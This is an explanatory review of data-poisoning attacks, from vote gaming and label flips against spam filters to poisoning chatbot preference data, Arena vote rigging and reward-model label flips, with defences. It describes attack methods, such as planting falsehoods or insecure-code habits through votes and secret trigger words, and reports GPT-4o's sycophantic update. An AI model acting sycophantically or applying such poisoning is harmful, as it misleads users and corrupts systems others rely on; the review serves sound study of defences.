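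Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off the Gmail filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. He and his colleagues at Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the number of accounts or reports involved, or say whether any of the attempts changed what reached people's inboxes.

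Bursztein distinguishes these campaigns, which he calls model skewing, from false reports against legitimate content. As an example of such reports, he describes a group of users of the online forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. He also mentions a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Neither example involves email, but a business could similarly have many accounts report a rival's newsletter as spam. Under the Berkeley scheme, that would be an availability attack, while marking one's own spam as legitimate is an integrity attack.

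### What providers can see

Only the provider sees the votes, so all of this evidence comes from providers or from researchers with access to a provider's data. Providers have little reason to publish more, because a detailed account of how they caught one campaign would help the next spammer avoid the same mistakes, and they don't like to tell customers that an attack worked.

The evidence is also limited to attacks that somebody noticed. Ramachandran and colleagues could estimate how often they flagged an honest account, but false votes that pass for honest ones are much harder to count. A successful campaign would appear in the provider's records as mail that people wanted. The reports are good evidence that spammers tried vote gaming on a large scale, and in the Hotmail case the provider says it was fooled. They don't show how often the attacks succeeded or how much extra spam people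 received. Four known attempts on Gmail in a few months could mean that Google catches nearly every attempt, or that it catches only the clumsy ones.

The same doubt applies to Mason's report that he had seen no dictionary-style attacks, but less strongly, because a giant email is much harder to overlook than a click.

### A wrong label from an honest user

The Berkeley group's third attack on SpamBayes, the pseudospam attack from *Misleading Learners*, gets the victim to supply the misleading label, so it can work on a home filter that does not depend on strangers' votes. The attacker sends messages that share features with the spam they plan to send later but do not look like spam to the reader. The victim files them as ham or leaves the filter's guess uncorrected, and the filter learns to associate those features with legitimate mail.

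The arithmetic is the reverse of the dictionary attack's. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ham messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the spam messages and 5 of the ham. The word's raw score is 0.91, which is strong evidence of spam. If the victim then receives 100 attack emails containing the word and files them as ham, the word occurs in 105 of 5,100 ham messages and its score falls to 0.33, which is mild evidence of ham.

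If the victim recognises the attack emails and marks them as spam, the score rises to 0.97 and the attacker is worse off than before. The attack emails therefore have to resemble the planned spam closely enough to mislead the filter without alerting the victim.

Whether the label is false is debatable. A pseudospam message may well deserve to be called legitimate when read on its own, and the victim has judged it honestly, so a defence that looks for dishonest voters would find none.

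### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Laboratory studies of label flips usually let the attacker reverse a fixed number of labels. Much of the early work targeted the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that represents each example as a point in space and is trained to find the boundary between two classes that leaves the most room on either side.

In 2011, Battista Biggio, Pavel Laskov and Blaine Nelson (the lead author of the SpamBayes attacks) tried both random and chosen label flips on SVMs. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they found that chosen flips could do damage even when the training method was designed to be robust. The survey also notes that flipping a label has an advantage for the attacker because it adds nothing strange to the example itself.

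Chosen flips do more harm because of how an SVM measures its errors. Let the label y be +1 for ham and −1 for spam, and let f(x) be the classifier's score for message x, positive if it thinks the message is ham. Training tries to keep down the total of

loss = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

plus a term that keeps the margin around the boundary wide. A borderline ham message with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.9, and flipping its label raises the loss only to 1.1. An obvious ham message with a score of 2 has no loss at all, but with its label flipped it has a loss of 3. The classifier can reduce that loss only by moving its boundary a long way toward the flipped message, or past it. Random flips land on both sides of the boundary and many of their effects cancel out. An attacker who chooses the flips can make them all push the boundary in the same direction.

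Finding the very best set of flips is hopeless in practice. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, calculated that there are about 7 × 10^30 ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and gave up on an exhaustive search after running it for a month. Their faster method looks for flips that minimise

g(S′, f′) − g(S′, f)

S′ is the training set with the flipped labels, f is the classifier trained on the unflipped labels, f′ is the classifier trained on the flipped ones, and g is the total loss plus the margin term. The best flips produce labels that strongly disagree with f's predictions but that f′ can fit easily. An attacker who chooses flips this way accounts for how the flips will change the classifier, while one who simply flips the most obvious examples considers only the classifier before the attack.

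In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 out of 100 labels on artificial data. The error rate of an SVM that can draw curved boundaries rose from 3.2% to 32.4% when they chose which labels to flip, but hardly changed when they flipped labels at random.

They then measured, on ten real datasets with 200 training examples each, how many labels an attacker must flip before the classifier does no better than a coin toss. For the SVM with curved boundaries, their method needed to flip 2% to 22% of the labels, depending on the dataset, while random flipping needed 7% to 42%. The advantage was smaller for SVMs with straight boundaries, where flipping the most obvious examples first took fewer flips than their method on four of the ten datasets, although they write that their method always needed the fewest.

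None of the ten datasets contains email, and 200 examples is a tiny training set. With curved boundaries, the share of labels the attacker needed to flip generally rose as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, so a provider with millions of votes may be harder to hurt. The attacker in these tests also knew the whole training set, which no spammer does. That may matter less than it seems, since the 2020 survey describes later work in which chosen flips succeeded against linear classifiers the attacker could not inspect. Another survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), lists spam filtering as an area where flips are particularly effective, and states that relabelling a small share of spam as legitimate is enough to reduce detection significantly.

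Vote gaming resembles chosen flips more than random ones, even if the spammer knows nothing about SVMs. All the votes go to messages the filter has already judged to be spam, and they all push the filter in the same direction. A method that copes well with careless users, whose mistakes go both ways, may therefore cope badly with a campaign. Xiao and colleagues found something similar when they attacked an SVM designed to tolerate wrong labels. It held up against random noise, but their chosen flips still badly degraded it.

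### Weighing votes by the voter's record

One defence is a reputation scheme, in which the provider scores each account and weights its votes by that score. The score rises when the account's reports agree with the provider's eventual verdict on a message and falls when they don't. Suppose 1,000 new accounts, each with a weight of 0.01, vote that a message is legitimate, and 50 established users, each with a weight of 0.9, report it as spam. The spammer would win a simple count by 1,000 to 50 but lose the weighted count by 45 to 10.

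This assumes that the provider can eventually learn the truth from something other than the votes. If the verdict depends on the votes, a large enough group of false accounts would confirm one another's reports and earn good scores.

It also assumes that accounts that voted honestly in the past will keep doing so. Newly opened accounts like the ones in the Hotmail complaint have no record to exploit, unless the spammer has them vote honestly for a while first. A stolen account comes with its owner's good record, so reputation is a weak defence against the accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues studied. Their clustering method can detect accounts without a bad record, but it relies on the accounts acting alike, and a spammer could try to vary their behaviour.

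Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as the user submits more of them. That works if accounts are scarce. In the Hotmail case, if two million accounts had shared 200,000 votes a day evenly, each would have voted about once every ten days, too rarely for any reasonable limit to affect them.

His other suggestions are checks on the finished filter. Before releasing a newly trained classifier, the provider can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences. It can also require the new classifier to pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. This test is much like RONI applied to a whole update instead of a single message. It takes much less computation because the provider does not have to retrain the filter for every suspect message, but it is also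 weak against targeted attacks. If a campaign helps only one spammer's mail, and the golden dataset contains nothing like that mail, the new classifier will pass.

### Correcting labels by their neighbours

Another approach checks whether each label fits its example, without considering the voters. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) compare each training example with the k most similar examples. If the proportion of these neighbours sharing the most common label reaches a threshold, the method assigns that label to the example, whatever its original label was.

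Paudice and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 in their main experiments. With only two classes, at least half of the neighbours always share the most common label, so at this threshold every example takes the majority label among its neighbours. A higher threshold would leave more of the original labels unchanged, but they found that it gave less protection.

One of their tests used Spambase, a public dataset that describes each email as a list of numbers. They trained a linear classifier on 100 emails and let a fully informed attacker choose which labels to flip, one at a time, always picking the most harmful one. With 20% of the labels flipped, the classifier's average error was 4.5 times as high as before. With relabelling, it was about the same as without an attack. The defence worked equally well on medical data and almost as well on handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling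 made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

The method relies on false labels being surrounded by true ones. The most damaging flips often are, since they tend to be far from the boundary. The method also needs a small set of trusted examples, 100 in these experiments, to choose the number of neighbours.

A real spam campaign would probably defeat this relabelling defence. Spam campaigns consist of many nearly identical messages, and if the spammer's accounts vote "not spam" on most of them, each message's closest neighbours will have the same false label. Relabelling would then keep the false labels and might reverse the honest reports. Paudice and colleagues recognised that defending against coordinated attack points would require more advanced techniques, which they left for future work.

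### Certified robustness

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that attaches a number, r, to each prediction, with a mathematical guarantee that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed any r of the training labels. The method does not involve finding the false labels.

The guarantee comes from adding random noise to the labels. Imagine training the classifier again and again, each time flipping every label with probability q, and then taking a majority vote of all these classifiers on a new message. If a share p of them agree with the majority, the verdict cannot change as long as

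r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q)))

With q at 30%, a majority of 90% is safe against 1 flip, a majority of 99% against 4, and a majority of 99.99% against 11. A more exact calculation certifies the same majorities against about twice as many flips. With a higher q, the same majority is safe against more flips, but large majorities are rarer because the classifiers learn from worse labels.

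Training thousands of classifiers would be far too slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a safe lower limit for p directly, with little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

They tested the method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. By flipping at most 23 labels, about 1.3% of the total, an attacker could change an undefended classifier's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The certified classifier was right, and guaranteed to stay right after 23 flips, on 81.3% of the test images. Both figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for each image, which is harder to defend against than a single attack on the whole test set. The protection also lowered ordinary accuracy. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, the certified classifier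 scored 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues mention spam filters as a reason for developing their method, but they tested it on images and film reviews. Its guarantee covers an attacker who changes only labels, and it requires that the features describing each example not be derived from the poisoned labels. A webmail spammer also writes the messages, so they add new examples as well as false labels.

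The provider would also have to know that the attacker controls no more than r labels. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the method guaranteed correct answers on half the test images with up to 175 labels (0.35%) flipped. Microsoft alleged up to 200,000 false votes a day. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Hotmail had far more mail to learn from. But a provider that cannot count the false votes it misses has no firm basis for choosing r.

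## Who can put false preferences into a chatbot's training data?

A webmail spammer can write a message and then vote on it. People who want to mislead a chatbot usually have less control, because the model writes the answers. What they control depends on how they reach the training data.

| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |
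| Publisher of a preference dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User voting in a chatbot's app | Yes | Only through the prompt | Yes |
| Visitor to a public comparison site | Yes | Only through the prompt | Yes |

### Paid annotators

A paid annotator may supply a large share of the data. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had split the 33,000 ranked prompts evenly, each would have ranked about 825, or 2.5%. Some annotators also write the prompts, as the malicious annotator does in Rando and Tramèr's study. But employers know who their annotators are and can compare their labels, although honest annotators disagree often enough to hide some false labels.

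Companies still used such annotators in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both on annotators' comparisons.

### Public preference datasets

Someone who publishes a preference dataset can make up the prompts, the answers and the labels. The difficulty is getting a developer to use it.

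Developers train on public preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA trained on 82,000 comparisons. About 50,000 came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and NVIDIA added pairs it had generated with language models.

A developer can also use a dataset's prompts without its labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into a chatbot, uses only the prompts from the public dataset HH-RLHF at its RLHF stage. The model being trained writes new answers, and a publicly available reward model scores them. Flipped labels in HH-RLHF would have no effect at that stage, but the developer has to trust whoever trained the reward model and whoever labelled its training data.

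### How much human judgement still reaches the model

Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable or rubric-graded tasks was a standard stage of post-training by 2026, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was an influential early example. According to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced learned preference rewards with fixed rules wherever a program could check the answer, because models learn to exploit a neural reward model's mistakes. One version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, a kind of reward that false votes can't affect.

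AI models now also do some of the labelling. For the safety comparisons in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had models write both answers. The safe answer automatically won if the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer beat a needless refusal if the prompt was harmless. No annotator chooses the winner, so an attacker would have to fool the software that sorts the answers into safe and unsafe.

Some chatbot training still uses human preferences, though. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a model that NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF to be good at conversation and to match human preferences. The training data included newly collected preference data. A reward model that reasons in words before scoring compared the answers of the model being trained with a fixed answer from another company's model.

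NVIDIA's documents show that at least one large developer was still collecting preferences in 2026, after automatic checks had become routine. They don't cover what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did that year.

### Hearts and thumbs

A chatbot's users can supply preference data without being hired to do so. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people left on answers from the Meta AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart. To give the model enough positive examples, the researchers built a training set of a million answers in which 10% had one.

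This makes each heart count for much more than its share of the traffic. A thousand false hearts would make up 1% of the 100,000 positive examples in the training set. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they left adversarial examples in the data because filtering out examples that worked against safety had helped only slightly. They relied on the separate safety reward to limit the harm. That reward might stop false hearts from making the model dangerous, but it probably wouldn't stop them from making it favour a certain brand.

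They then tuned versions of a Llama model with different weights on the heart reward and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. Answers received 9.7% more hearts than before with the lower weight and 28% more with the higher weight. The model became more cheerful. With the higher weight, it also started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

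Nobody planned the goodbyes, which arose because the reward model had learned a pattern in honest votes and tuning exaggerated it. A group of users who consistently rewarded some other behavior might be able to train it into the chatbot in the same way, although Han and colleagues did not test that.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that was already in wide use. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The votes probably made the problem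 worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and votes were only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested separately.

Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, whose votes were among the measures of success. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

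It is unclear how new this use of votes was. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, took the later account to mean that this was the first extra reward based on votes. He thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

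OpenAI's account is good evidence that votes can help change a deployed model, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. We can't infer from it how many votes an attacker would need, because the honest votes came from a very large number of people who shared a weakness for flattery.

### LLM Hypnosis

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a single user could do on purpose. Their attacker writes prompts and votes on the model's answers, but can't see or edit the training data.

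Votes can only reward answers the model has already written, so an attacker can't use them to teach a false answer the model never gives. Votes also have nothing to teach if the model always gives that answer. The attacker therefore looks for prompts that leave the model about equally likely to give the true answer or the false one, and votes for the false one. If those prompts resemble the questions other people will ask, the model is more likely to give them the false answer too.

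A simplified case shows why an even split works best. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true answer otherwise. In a single training step, an upvote for the false answer pushes the model toward it by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The attacker gets to cast that upvote in a share p of attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

p(1 − p)

This figure is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives the false answer half the time (p = 0.5). If the model gives it only 5% of the time, the figure is about 0.05, so each attempt achieves about a fifth as much.

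Such prompts were easy to find. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the false answer 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the similarly sized model used for the main results, gave it 68% of the time, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 gave it 43%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so its result shows only that a stronger model would also produce false answers for an attacker to reward.

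The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback.

The first experiment measured what an attacker with privileged access could do by putting false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. An ordinary user could not insert answers this way, but the publisher of a poisoned dataset could, because they would control the answers as well as the labels.

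The attacks that used only prompts and votes had weaker and less consistent results.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented creature | From 5% to 51% or 65% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | Almost no effect |
| An insecure habit in computer code | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

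Each multiple-choice question had only two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. For the invented creature, the model was nearly always correct before the votes, but afterward it picked the false option 51% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. That rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. The result for financial news is the clearest, although the model was already wrong about a third of the time before the attack.

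When asked open-ended questions, the model usually answered with what it had learned before the poisoned training. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the false facts rarely appeared. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect more poisoned data to close the gap, but one preliminary result is weak evidence for that.

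The code attack did carry over to open-ended requests. It encouraged the model to write code that switches off a check protecting data sent over the internet. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than teaching the model something that contradicts what it has already learned. If they are right, ordinary users are more likely to change a chatbot's habits than its answers about well-known facts.

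They also report that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and does little to counteract them. The finding deserves to be taken seriously, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and small datasets. Meta's training set of hearts was a hundred times as large, and the study did not test whether 100 votes would have an effect in a dataset of that size.

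The training method made a big difference. With DPO instead of KTO, the same attack on the invented creature produced a figure of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. It describes the effects as comparable to those of KTO, but either reading is far below 65%.

The model's general knowledge hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only its scores on standard exams would probably miss the attack. Commercial developers may have other safeguards, which Hillel and colleagues could not test. They told major providers about the problem.

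### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then uses all the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each model. Reward models use the same formula to score single answers.

Some of this data reaches developers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that when the site tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer to help improve the model. LMArena also promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists part of a public set of Arena comparisons among NVIDIA's RLHF data. An AI judge scored the new model's answers, so NVIDIA may have needed only the prompts, but it's unclear from the document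 whether NVIDIA also used the votes.

Training on Arena data can change a model substantially. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated, based on how often each company's models appeared on the site, that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The estimates don't show what either company did with the data. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

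Anyone who wants to rig the ranking first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that, given suitable prompts, simple classifiers that counted the words in an answer could recognise a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears.

In simulations based on past votes, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. The model the attacker wants to promote rarely appears, so the attacker would have to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second, or roughly 65 for every useful vote.

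Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a chosen model by also using votes on comparisons that don't include it. This works because the models' scores are all connected, and a model's rank depends on its rivals' scores. A vote against the rival just above the chosen model can lower that rival's score. A vote for a model that the chosen one often beats can make those wins count for more.

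They simulated this by adding votes to about 1.7 million past ones. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who always knew which models were answering could move a model up by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. Min and colleagues report that some improvements took only hundreds of votes. In a more realistic simulation, where a classifier had to guess the models' names, the average gain was five places if the attacker had access to past votes and three if not.

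In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes could raise many models by two or three places, and adding up to 10,000 raised some by as many as 20. Models near the top were harder to move.

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no false votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly, so the model wins more often and its score rises. As in the pseudospam attack on SpamBayes, nobody labels anything dishonestly, so a search for dishonest voters would find nothing.

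Arena already limited how many votes people could cast and tried to block bots. After *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* exposed the problem, Arena began adding logins and further bot checks. These measures make an attack harder but probably cannot rule one out. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. When they instead discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, their better attacks could still raise a model six or seven places.

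These studies used copies of old votes, and none trained a chatbot on the rigged data. Changing a ranking is also a different goal from changing a model's behaviour. If a developer trained a new model on votes that always favoured one company's model, the new model would probably pick up some of the favoured model's style. An attacker who wanted to plant a particular falsehood would have to choose prompts and votes for that purpose, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, and hope that the developer used them.

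### Has anyone done this to a deployed chatbot?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed chatbot's preference data. Han and colleagues mention adversarial feedback at Meta but describe no organised campaign. In January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because chatbot developers, like webmail providers, are usually the only ones who can see the votes in their apps.

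The poisoning campaigns that made the news in 2026 targeted text on the web. In January, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it as training data. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's members were said to work for major American AI companies, and that it was unclear whether the companies could filter the code out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that also aims to feed future models bad information.

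AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. For a time, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated one of these stories, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The system may well have retrieved the posts while answering, in which case they did not need to be in any model's training data. The people behind these campaigns write text that they hope AI systems will use, but they don't get to vote on the systems' responses.

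## How many flipped comparisons does it take to corrupt a reward model?

The number depends mostly on how many honest comparisons conflict with the attacker's goal. In one experiment, about 90 flipped labels out of 30,000 made a reward model score a single bad answer above nearly every other answer. Attacks meant to make a chatbot's answers generally longer have used thousands of flips. As with support vector machines, random flips do far less harm than deliberately chosen ones.

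All the attackers here use label flips alone.

### Thirteen flips in ten thousand

Suppose people compare the same two answers, A and B, many times, and 90% of them prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these records best when the gap between the two rewards is

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

Now suppose somebody flips 10% of the labels at random. Most of the flips turn a vote for A into a vote for B, but a few do the opposite. The share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The gap between the two scores shrinks to log(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.52, but A still scores higher.

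The same holds for any starting majority. If a share p of people prefer A, and random flips hit a share ε of the labels, the new share p′ follows

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random (ε = 10%), every majority keeps 80% of its lead on average. Random flips can't reverse any preference, on average, until they change more than half of all the labels.

An attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip needs far fewer. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons, but only 30 concern the attacker's topic. People preferred A in 27 of those and B in 3. Flipping 12 of the 27 produces a tie. A thirteenth flip puts B ahead by 16 to 14, so flipping 0.13% of the data is enough to reverse the order, though the reward gap is only 0.13. Reversing the original 27 to 3 split takes 24 flips, or 0.24% of the data.

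Thirteen random flips would probably miss the topic altogether. The chance that even one of them lands on the 30 comparisons is about 4%.

This example ignores the other 9,970 comparisons, which matter because a real reward model scores answers by features that many topics share. If A is accurate and polite while B is wrong and rude, honest labels on other topics will also favour answers like A, and the attacker will need more flips. If the topic is a little-known company, the 30 comparisons may be almost all the relevant evidence in the data.

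*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack of this kind by a dishonest training platform. The platform flips some or all of the comparisons on a chosen topic and no others, so the reward model misjudges answers on that topic. A secret trigger word isolates the attack's target even better, because no honest comparison contains it.

### Random flips in trained reward models

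Experiments with real reward models also show that random flips degrade them gradually. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on the public dataset HH-RLHF after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels at random. The average gap in score between the better and worse answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The formula predicts roughly these figures, giving about 19% for a pair with a 90% majority.

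Accuracy fell much more slowly than the gap. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would be unlikely to notice the swaps.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Average accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. Random labels are often right by chance, so the share of wrong labels was smaller than the share of random ones. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on difficult chat questions, probably because people's preferences about safety are clearer.

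Large errors can also go unnoticed in practice. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which answer was chosen as better in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only months after the release, by inspecting the data by hand.

The damage depended heavily on which labels Wu swapped. One test swapped 30% of the labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and another swapped 30% on the pairs with the largest. The small-gap swaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while the large-gap swaps left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the small-gap swaps reversed 40% of the model's preferences, compared with 23% for the large-gap swaps.

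This looks like the opposite of what happens with support vector machines, where a flip far from the boundary has the largest effect on the loss. Wu argues that close calls contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. A model may also be able to fit reversed close calls without contradicting much else in the data, whereas a reversed clear case conflicts with every similar example. The most damaging flips that Xiao and colleagues found were likewise ones that the poisoned classifier could easily fit.

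Both kinds of swap were meant only to make the reward model worse. An attacker with a specific goal can choose what to swap much more precisely.

### Promoting one bad answer

A separate group, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested attacks meant to change the score of a particular answer. The attacker might be an anonymous annotator recruited online, someone who bribes annotators, or the author of malware that submits false comparisons from other people's devices. People may not notice that last kind of tampering. When Wu secretly presented answers that 50 paid participants had rejected as the ones they had chosen, the participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. Many went on to justify the choice they hadn't made.

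Wu and colleagues give the attacker one of two goals. A promotion attack tries to raise the reward of a target answer, and a demotion attack tries to lower it. For promotion, they measure

success = the chance that r(target) ≥ r(an answer drawn at random)

A success rate of 50% means the target has reached the middle of the ranking, and 100% means it has reached the top. The main tests used the hardest possible targets, since the attacker had to promote the answer with the lowest reward in the dataset or demote the one with the highest.

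A high success rate means only that the reward model overrates one answer. The model may be no worse in general, and a chatbot may never write that answer.

The group developed two ways of choosing which labels to flip. The more mathematical one works out how retraining would respond to a small change in each label. It treats a label as a number that can vary continuously, and calculates

change in the trained parameters = −H⁻¹ × change in the gradient of the loss

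Here the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The attacker can use them to estimate how much each label affects the target's reward compared with the average reward. Because the attacker doesn't know where the developer's training will start, they repeat the estimate from several random starting points, then flip the labels with the largest estimated effects.

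H has one row and one column for every parameter. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that would be about 5 × 10^19 entries, which makes the method impractical. One version of the method took about 12 hours per attack even on a much smaller network that learned from Atari screens.

The other method only needs a measure of similarity. To promote an answer, the attacker flips the comparisons whose losing answer most resembles the target, so that answers like the target now win. To demote an answer, the attacker flips the comparisons whose winning answer resembles it. Similarity can mean closeness in the raw features, closeness in the network's internal representation, or a small difference in the rewards from a clean model. An annotator could do something like this by eye.

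The group tested both methods on simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews, but tested only the similarity method on a language model. These are the results for promotion.

| Task | Training comparisons | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | About 30,000 | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 5% | 100% |
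| Amazon reviews, linear model | 4,500 | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 1,250 | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 1,250 | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D, simulated robots | 1,250 | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | Not stated | 5% | Nearly 50% |

Demotion was somewhat easier for the robots. In Hopper, flipping 1% of the labels, about a dozen, worked almost every time.

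None of these attacks reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons much, especially at poisoning rates of 5% or less. The standard defences the group tried barely affected the attack on the language model.

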